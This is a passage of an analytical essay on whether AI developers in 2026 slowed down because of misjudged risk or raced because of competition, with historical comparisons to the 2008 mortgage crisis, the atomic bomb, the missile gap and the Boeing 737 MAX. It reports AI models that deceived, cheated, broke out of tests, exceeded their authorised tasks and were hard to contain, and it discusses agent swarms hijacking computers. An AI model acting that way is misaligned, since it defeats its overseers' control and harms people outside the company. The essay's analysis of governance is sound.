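But a short pause is consistent with racing. In the worked example, an actor with an enmity of 1 that knows the true 40 percent risk gets a payoff of 0.42 from going fast. Suppose a brief pause would cut its own takeover risk to 38 percent. The pause is worth taking if the actor's chance of winning, which is 70 percent without the pause, stays above about 68 percent. Even an actor that dreads losing should therefore pause for two weeks if doing so barely lowers its chance of winning.

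OpenAI also had reasons to pause unrelated to its view of takeover risk. Its framework already committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after slowing the model.

### Who asked for joint limits?

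A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that cites competitive pressure and asks for the means to slow down later. Most signers were ordinary employees, but some, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, help decide what their companies build. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The statement was therefore partly a company position, and less of an employee revolt than the number of signatures suggests. Support was also uneven across companies. A copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

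Some signers described the race in terms close to those of the formal models. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." OpenAI's own training pause, though only partial, suggests this is a little too strong. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

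In early September, Pachocki gave a blunter warning, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. He was asking for restraint before an agreement, which went further than the employees' statement.

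Pachocki also said that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI, but he warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2026). A developer with no desire to win can still accept this argument if it expects somebody else's AI to be dangerous, which is how distrust produces haste in the Saviour's Trap.

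Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to align superintelligence. He and Coxon apparently held similar views of the risk but made opposite choices about whether to stay. If the most worried people are the most likely to leave, resignations like Coxon's make the remaining staff more optimistic on average.

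### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. One of the two reasons he gives for changing his mind "over the last few months" is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

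The other reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Amodei argues that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also says that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and points to similar but milder ones elsewhere, including at Anthropic. A developer's response to a rival's accident depends heavily on whether it thinks the accident shows a risk for everybody or only for the rival. Suppose an actor with an enmity of 0.2 thinks that haste carries a 20 percent takeover risk for everybody. Under the decision formula, it narrowly favors going fast (0.752 against 0.733). If a rival's accident convinces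 it that the risk is 40 percent for everybody, it goes carefully. If it blames the rival's sloppiness and raises only its estimate for the rival to 40 percent, the advantage of going fast grows from 0.019 to 0.083.

Amodei's reasoning has a third element, timing, which neither of the two usual explanations covers. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

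A belief about how much care helps can change an actor's choice by itself. In the worked example with accurate beliefs and an enmity of 0.2, being careful is the better choice only if it brings the actor's own takeover risk below 24 percent. So someone who thought in 2023 that slowing down would hardly help could have judged the danger correctly and still hurried, even with a fairly friendly rival.

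The essay proposes three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

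Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei says the second requires coordination across the industry, some of which would be legally difficult without government support, and the third requires global coordination. This division roughly fits the racing explanation, since evaluators take up staff time and reduce a company's privacy, while a limit on progress could make it lose its lead.

### Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg reply

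Two of Amodei's main competitors responded warmly. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its development of AI, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Neither man had to give anything up to agree in public, though OpenAI had at least paused some training the month before.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. He wrote that every lab had the incentive and ability to train its models at a safe pace, and that companies already faced "significant liability" for harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports him saying that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide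 slowdown*, places him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can."

Zuckerberg is in effect saying that little of the harm companies do to others is an externality, because the law already makes them pay for it. This is reasonable for ordinary accidents but works badly for a takeover, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue it afterwards. The Muse delay does show that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. But releasing a personal assistant a few months late is not the same as slowing the growth of capabilities, and Meta's own chief scientist had signed a statement that competition discourages companies from slowing that growth alone.

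Zuckerberg said that companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards self-improving AI, a point the other leaders had reason to avoid. The advice suited Meta, which was behind in that race, but a developer could follow it without a treaty.

### The shelved model and the White House accord

At the end of September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

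This is stronger evidence than the August delay that developers can show restraint without an agreement, because OpenAI gave up a scheduled product over the model's own behaviour while competing closely with Anthropic. But a deceptive assistant is also bad for business, so a company that thought AI takeover was impossible might still refuse to sell one.

On 29 September the companies had a chance to agree on something together. At the White House, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that companies should put in place:

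- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties, though it left open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

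Nothing in these four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The accord that six of the companies met and signed contains no joint limits, but this is weak evidence either way about whether they would accept an enforceable limit if a government offered one. Their host opposed new rules, and competitors who agree among themselves to slow production can break competition law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

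The first of Amodei's steps went ahead. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Those evaluators publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

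In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) expects arrangements like these to fail. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and lets them impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the pay is equal, the money will probably come from someone with a stake in the company. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

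METR has been tougher than this suggests. In October it called Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment far from adequate. But it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its access depends on Anthropic's permission. Evaluators can correct a misjudged risk by showing a company, or the public, what the company has missed. They can reduce the disadvantage of acting on that knowledge while rivals continue only if every rival has evaluators too and each company can trust what the others' evaluators find.

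### November's releases and the second essay

Developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards, and only approved organisations can apply for it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so shelving GPT-6.1 left only a short gap in its releases.

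In his second essay, also published in November, Amodei proposes that any American law on frontier AI include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these voluntarily. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely.

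Amodei is saying, unusually directly, that Anthropic keeps going because of a belief about safety and not because of a rival. If that is true, showing that the belief was wrong would lead one of the world's leading developers to stop. But Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states winning as a reason in the same sentence, and Anthropic would still face that danger if it learned its systems were unsafe. Anthropic had also removed its earlier promise to pause from its safety policy in February, partly because of competitors.

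Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei must believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them. He concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its rivals into both. One is towards safety practices that he considers inadequate, and the other is towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that a company can also set an example from second place, so the strategy doesn't strictly require Anthropic to lead.

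### Holding back a model is not slowing capability growth

The table sorts the main responses by whether the developer waited for others. It also shows what each act slowed.

| Response | Kind of restraint | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Without an agreement | Capability growth, briefly |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August | Without an agreement | One release and some internal work |
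| Anthropic says it need not pause, August | None | Nothing |
| Anthropic admits evaluators, from September | Without an agreement | Nothing directly |
| Employees' statement; Amodei's second and third steps | Conditional on others | Nothing by themselves |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Without an agreement | One release |
| White House accord, September | Joint but voluntary | Nothing directly |
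| Anthropic and OpenAI release new models, November | None | Nothing |

Only the first two rows involve slowing development itself. Holding back a finished model protects the public from that model, but its developer can keep using it internally, including to build the next one. Computing power that would have served customers also becomes available for research, so a company could withhold every model it made and still develop AI faster than any other.

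The incident happened during testing, when no customers were using the agents. OpenAI concluded from this in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some insiders said that training should stop. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

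If the report is right, developers had strong evidence that their own systems were dangerous and had so far responded mostly by not selling them. Withholding a model also leaves outsiders with less evidence, because they can't examine it.

The one clear slowdown was two weeks, or between 2 and 4 percent of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's largest training run was on hold for longer, but capabilities clearly kept growing. In early September, the company announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems.

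### Washington and the appeal to China

The American government's position changed more in tone than in substance. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the accord, and in early October he announced a federal AI task force. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

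Trump's September position looks like misjudged risk, at least if he meant what he said, because calling a danger a hoax implies that it is close to zero. His November position looks more like racing, because he accepts that some danger exists but makes precautions conditional on a rival. Any official who learned that the danger was real could change in the same way. Correcting the misjudgment would not produce much restraint, because the rivalry would remain.

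Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the racing argument most plainly. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters." Taken literally, this implies an enmity of 1 or close to it, since hardly any outcome could be worse than losing. Officials exaggerate in public, and Bessent was not estimating takeover risk. But an official who believed what he said would not respond to an incident like July's by slowing down alone.

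Like the other appeals to China, this is an argument only against a unilateral pause. The White House made some progress with Beijing that autumn. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline would not slow anyone's AI development, but it could help each side learn about dangers the other has discovered.

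The companies used the argument about China more flexibly. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of AI technology to China while seeking agreement with it on safety. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's argument as saying that there are other ways to restrain China, and that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. On that view, the rivalry with China limits how much the United States can slow down, but the United States has not reached that limit.

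### What else changed in 2026?

The events of 2026 are an imperfect test of how developers respond to evidence of danger, because the same events also made AI look more valuable. A model that can find hidden flaws in everybody's software is both a threat and a weapon, and a model that solves a Millennium Prize problem is a sign of how much the winner of the race might gain. A developer could become more worried about takeover and more afraid of losing the race in the same week, so it might hardly change its behaviour even if it had taken the evidence of danger seriously.

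Both leading companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could push them toward speed or caution. Investors want growth, but shares in a company whose agents attack other firms are hard to sell. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not cut off its funding. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors believe.

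Developers also had a political reason to look careful. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue in November's congressional elections, in which Democrats won both houses. A voluntary pause or accord can help persuade legislators that they don't need to act. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

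### Did belief change behaviour?

Developers may have learned something in 2026 and acted on it. A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic in August supports this reading. Both faced the same competition, but the worst evidence was about OpenAI's systems, and only OpenAI paused. OpenAI was also under more public pressure, which could also explain the pause. Still, the wider monitoring, the training pause and the shelved model are hard to explain if competition prevented developers from slowing down alone.

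Another reading is that beliefs changed but the race kept behaviour much the same. Developers took the steps that required weeks of work or computing power, but made the steps that might lose them the lead conditional on everyone else taking them too. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. The signers almost certainly had different estimates of the risk, so their number adds little to the argument, but the contrast they describe between Anthropic's warnings and its behaviour is real.

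This pattern of acting alone on easy steps and together on burdensome ones fits racing well but doesn't prove it. A developer whose estimate of the risk had risen only a little would also take easy precautions and put off burdensome ones. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need each developer's risk estimates from before and after July.

Karpf offers a third reading, that the leading company is seeking an advantage. He thinks Amodei's worry is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was winning the race and did not delay its listing. He also says that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require of others. Amodei's essay gives Karpf some support, because Amodei promises in it time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and a leader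 has an obvious interest in an agreement that slows everyone equally.

Some facts fit this reading badly. Musk and Altman supported the plan, even though by Karpf's account it would protect a competitor's lead. They may have hoped to catch up, as the trailing firm does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* while the leader pauses. A speed limit on self-improving AI would also bind the company closest to achieving it. And in the second essay, written after Karpf's criticism, Amodei opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, neither of which particularly helps a market leader.

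An agreement can serve the leader's interests and still make everyone safer. In the models described earlier, racers often do better by accepting joint limits, and a leader that hopes to gain from those limits has more reason to sign. Self-interest becomes a problem when the leader writes the terms, or drops them once they start to work against its interests. Karpf expects Anthropic to drop them, but nobody can check that prediction until a limit would hold back a model Anthropic wants to build.

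## Past cases where error and competition could be separated

Nobody outside the AI companies can tell how dangerous their leaders privately thought AI was in 2026. We know far more about some older cases, because lawsuits, official inquiries and declassified files have revealed what people believed at the time.

### Did mortgage bankers trust their own products?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. When house prices fell, many borrowers stopped paying and the securities lost much of their value. The bankers may have expected prices to keep rising, or they may have known the loans were bad and sold them anyway because they earned bonuses on each deal, competitors were doing the same, and most of the losses would fall on others.

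*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used bankers' personal home purchases and sales to test whether they expected a crash. Managers who packaged mortgages earned bonuses for it whatever they believed about house prices, but nobody paid them to buy a second home. If they expected a crash, they should have sold property or at least stopped buying it.

Cheng and colleagues took 400 managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. Most were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors, so they were close to the mortgage market but didn't run their firms. One comparison group was 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders but worked for similar firms and also earned well in the boom. The other was 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and location. Public records showed which homes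 all 1,200 people had bought and sold.

The table shows the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in each year of the bubble. Purchases are second homes and moves to more expensive homes. Sales are homes that people sold without replacing.

| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Purchases, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Purchases, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
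| Sales, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sales, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sales, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either comparison group in all three years, and their lead over the analysts in 2005 was too large to attribute to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than around New York, where the bubble was smaller. The managers did not buy cheaper homes relative to their incomes or borrow on safer terms. Between 2000 and 2010, their trades left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they started with, and their loss was 2.7 percentage points larger than the analysts'. People who issued mortgage securities did even worse than people who invested in them, which is hard to explain if the issuers knew prices would fall.

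This is good evidence that typical managers did not foresee a general fall in house prices. It doesn't show what they thought of the riskiest loans, since they didn't live in the homes those loans paid for. Some may also have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show. Their pay could still have caused their optimism. Cheng and colleagues point out that badly designed incentives can distort beliefs, and their tests can't show where a belief came from.

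### Evidence that the banks knew

Griffin (2020), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, reviews research that points the other way. One study compared loan records with independent data and found that 48.8 percent of the loans behind privately issued mortgage securities misstated at least one of three things: the home's value, a second mortgage on it, or whether the owner lived there. Banks had paid outside firms to check the loans, then waived many of the failures through. In settlements with the US Department of Justice, 11 banks confirmed that such problems were widely known inside them. (Griffin is an owner of a company in litigation against banks over mortgage fraud, and so has an interest in this conclusion.)

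Some of this evidence concerns rivalry. Credit rating agencies, which banks paid to grade the securities, raised some grades above what their own models supported just to match a competitor. Without such adjustments, one type of security that got the top grade, AAA, would have got BBB, several steps lower. The lenders that misreported the most also gained market share the fastest until 2006. Careful firms were less likely to win business, so this was a race in the sense used here.

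Griffin objects that the managers in the home-purchase study were too junior to see the whole picture, and that rich people may buy houses even if they suspect a bubble. *Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (Peydró, Akin and Marin, 2016) gives some support to the objection about rank. It examined whether insiders at 170 banks had sold their own bank's shares before house prices peaked in spring 2006. Banks whose top five executives had sold unusually heavily had worse share returns in the crisis. Among banks with above-average exposure to property, one standard deviation more selling by these executives was associated with a return about 13 percentage points lower. Sales by middle-ranking officers did not predict a bank's returns.

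So the people at the top may have known more than the people who packaged the loans, but when they knew it is disputed. Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, finds that insiders at banks with high exposure to housing began to trade differently from those at banks with low exposure only in mid-2006, when house prices had started to fall. Research that Griffin cites also found that chief executives lost an average of $30 million on their own banks' shares. Griffin concedes that economists have not agreed on whether top bankers saw the crisis coming.

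Peydró and colleagues also found that the banks whose executives sold the most shares did not then cut their lending risks or dividends. One possible reason is that banks often judge executives against peers at other banks, so no executive gains by holding back first. Other possible reasons are long contracts, a bank's habits and executives with too little power to change course. The share sales can't show which of these mattered.

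Bankers could have known about the bad loans and still misjudged the crash. While house prices are rising, a borrower who lied about their income can sell at a profit, so even a fraudulent loan may get repaid. A bank that passed bad loans along to keep up with its rivals, while wrongly assuming that prices would not fall nationwide, was both racing and mistaken. Removing either the competitive pressure or the false assumption might have made it much more careful.

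### What would the same test look like for AI developers?

A developer's savings can be evidence of their beliefs in the same way as a banker's house. Someone who expects AI to end the world soon has less reason to put money into a pension. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares has not paid into a retirement account for ten years, and that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. This shows that Soares believes his own forecast, but he is a critic of the AI companies and does not run one.

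Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has said that people won't need to save for retirement because AI will make everyone so rich, according to *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026). A developer who spent all their savings could therefore be expecting either extinction or great wealth for everyone. Economists face the same problem when they try to infer investors' beliefs about AI from financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to bring very fast growth or to kill them.

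Savings would be a poor test even without Musk's kind of optimism, because people can do little privately to prepare for a catastrophe that spares nobody. A developer who foresees a takeover has nothing to sell that would help, whereas a banker who foresaw the crash could sell a house and keep the money. Suppose a developer puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 20 percent. Money they save now for use after that has an 80 percent chance of being useful to them, which in effect cuts a 5 percent annual return to about 2.7 percent. If they put the risk at 2 percent, the return is in effect 4.8 percent. People's other reasons for saving or spending could easily hide a difference of that size. As a commenter on *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) points out, even a person with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the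 other 20 percent.

Share sales have the same weakness as evidence of whether AI executives fear an AI takeover. Bank executives who sold early kept their money when the shares fell, but after an AI takeover, cash would be as worthless as AI shares. An AI executive who sold might think the shares are overpriced or just want to own something else.

Private behaviour is better evidence of how seriously people take a disaster when some people could survive it. According to a translation in 不懂经 (2026), *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed an AI safety researcher who was building a shelter with filtered air and three years of food, in case AI helped to create a deadly germ. The shelter makes sense only for someone who takes the danger of such a germ seriously. It would not protect anyone from an AI system that controlled the world outside.

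A well-paid researcher gives up a lot by resigning, but the decision depends on more than their estimate of the risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior colleagues who publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning stayed at Anthropic.

A better test might use smaller dangers. Researchers could ask whether the people who approve an AI agent for release let it run unsupervised on their own computers, with access to their bank accounts. Those who refused would probably have little trust in it. But this would only measure their trust in today's agents, and they could trust those completely while fearing the ones they plan to build in two years.

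### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

In 2026 the evidence of danger grew while competition among AI developers stayed much the same. By contrast, in the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, the scientists' estimate of the most extreme danger hardly changed after the first year, but the rival they feared turned out not to be racing.

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it almost certainly could not, because the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. Teller and two co-authors confirmed this in a detailed report for the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1946, after five bombs had exploded, though they still called further work on the subject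 "highly desirable".

Compton, who had said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a real chance of igniting the atmosphere, reportedly set a limit on that chance. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959, after interviewing him, that the project would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. If the limit was real, it was strict. With 2.3 billion people alive, it allowed for about 7,000 deaths on average, and it was more than 30,000 times lower than the 10 percent at the bottom of Amodei's range for a catastrophe from AI.

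As far as anyone can tell, the scientists did not misjudge this risk, but they made serious mistakes in related calculations. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the blast.

Many Manhattan Project scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But in 1942 Germany had given up any large effort to build one. American intelligence officers learned this in late 1944, when they found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of that year once it was clear there was no German bomb, and is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the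 laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

An actor that loses its only rival should become careful under the decision formula, since it is then sure to finish first. Los Alamos sped up instead, so by 1945 fear of a German bomb can't have been what kept the work going. The project had acquired other reasons:

- The United States was still fighting Japan, and every month of war cost lives. This is a reason to hurry even without a rival.
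- General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, testified that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy since soon after taking charge in 1942.
- Rotblat recalled in 1985 that the reason colleagues gave most often was plain scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

The case is weaker as evidence about recklessness. The scientists already thought that ignition was practically impossible, so more time would have reduced that risk very little. The case does show that a project can continue after the rivalry that started it has ended. OpenAI's founders feared Google, while people in the industry now tend to cite China. A developer that says it would stop if its rival did may already have found another reason to continue.

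### A missile gap that did not exist

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets might have 500 in the early 1960s, but in 1961 they had four.

The mistake in this case was about the race itself, and people could make it even if they were right about how terrible nuclear weapons were. Being wrong about whether China is racing towards superintelligence would be the same kind of mistake.

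Americans who faced the same Soviet Union disagreed about how far ahead it was in missiles, which helps to separate the effects of error from those of rivalry. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from secret U-2 spy flights. They covered only part of the Soviet Union but showed no sign of a large missile force, and he resisted the biggest requests for new missiles. Senator John F. Kennedy and others who believed the Soviet Union was ahead called for a faster build-up. Beliefs about Soviet strength seem to have affected how many missiles people wanted, but so did their interests. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones.

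Satellite photographs then settled the question while the rivalry was as bitter as ever. In September 1961, a month after the Berlin Wall went up, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. If the mistake had been the only cause of the build-up, the United States could have stopped soon afterwards. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, refused the Air Force the thousands of missiles it wanted, but the country still had 1,000 new Minuteman missiles in place by 1967. McNamara said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He was partly defending his own decisions, but his statement still suggests that better information would have made the race smaller without ending it.

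AI developers would be harder to count than missiles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a technology with many uses and not a particular weapon. Satellites can photograph data centres as easily as missile silos, but the pictures don't show what the models inside can do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

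Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320 in December 2010. Boeing committed to the MAX the next summer, after American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. In a report published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that this competition put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX, so it had a strong reason not to present MCAS as something new that pilots had to learn.

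What Boeing knew is less clear. In an essay from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that management knew about the flaws in the system and downplayed them. The official findings are more mixed:

- The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft. It went on assuming that pilots would react within four seconds.
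- Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed the industry's guidelines but were wrong.
- The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA. It blamed two technical pilots for misleading the regulator and said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. A jury acquitted the only one of them to stand trial.

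Someone at Boeing had evidence of the danger, but investigators did not establish that the people who set the schedule understood it. The rivalry also helped keep people ignorant, because Boeing wanted to avoid extra training and so said little about MCAS to regulators and pilots, who were the most likely to have noticed the mistake.

Error and competition are easier to separate in the months between the two 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing and the FAA had learned much more about the danger while Airbus was as strong a competitor as before. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Competition may explain why Boeing did not ground its own planes, but the FAA had no rival. Both seem to have thought that a warning to pilots would keep passengers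 safe in the meantime, so misjudgment probably played a large part even after the first crash.

### What carries over to AI

The cases of the bankers and Boeing suggest that people under competitive pressure often know about particular faults but misjudge the total risk they create. AI developers could easily be in the same position. They know that their agents sometimes cheat and break out of tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but they may still be wrong about how much danger this implies for more capable systems. To find out, outsiders would need to ask the decision-makers about the total risk as well as the faults.

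Most of what we know about the banks and Boeing comes from courts and investigators who could demand internal documents after a disaster. There would be no such inquiry after an AI takeover, so researchers would need to gather the evidence beforehand. If developers recorded their risk estimates before each major decision and lodged them with an outside body, researchers could at least compare those estimates with the developers' behaviour before a takeover happened.

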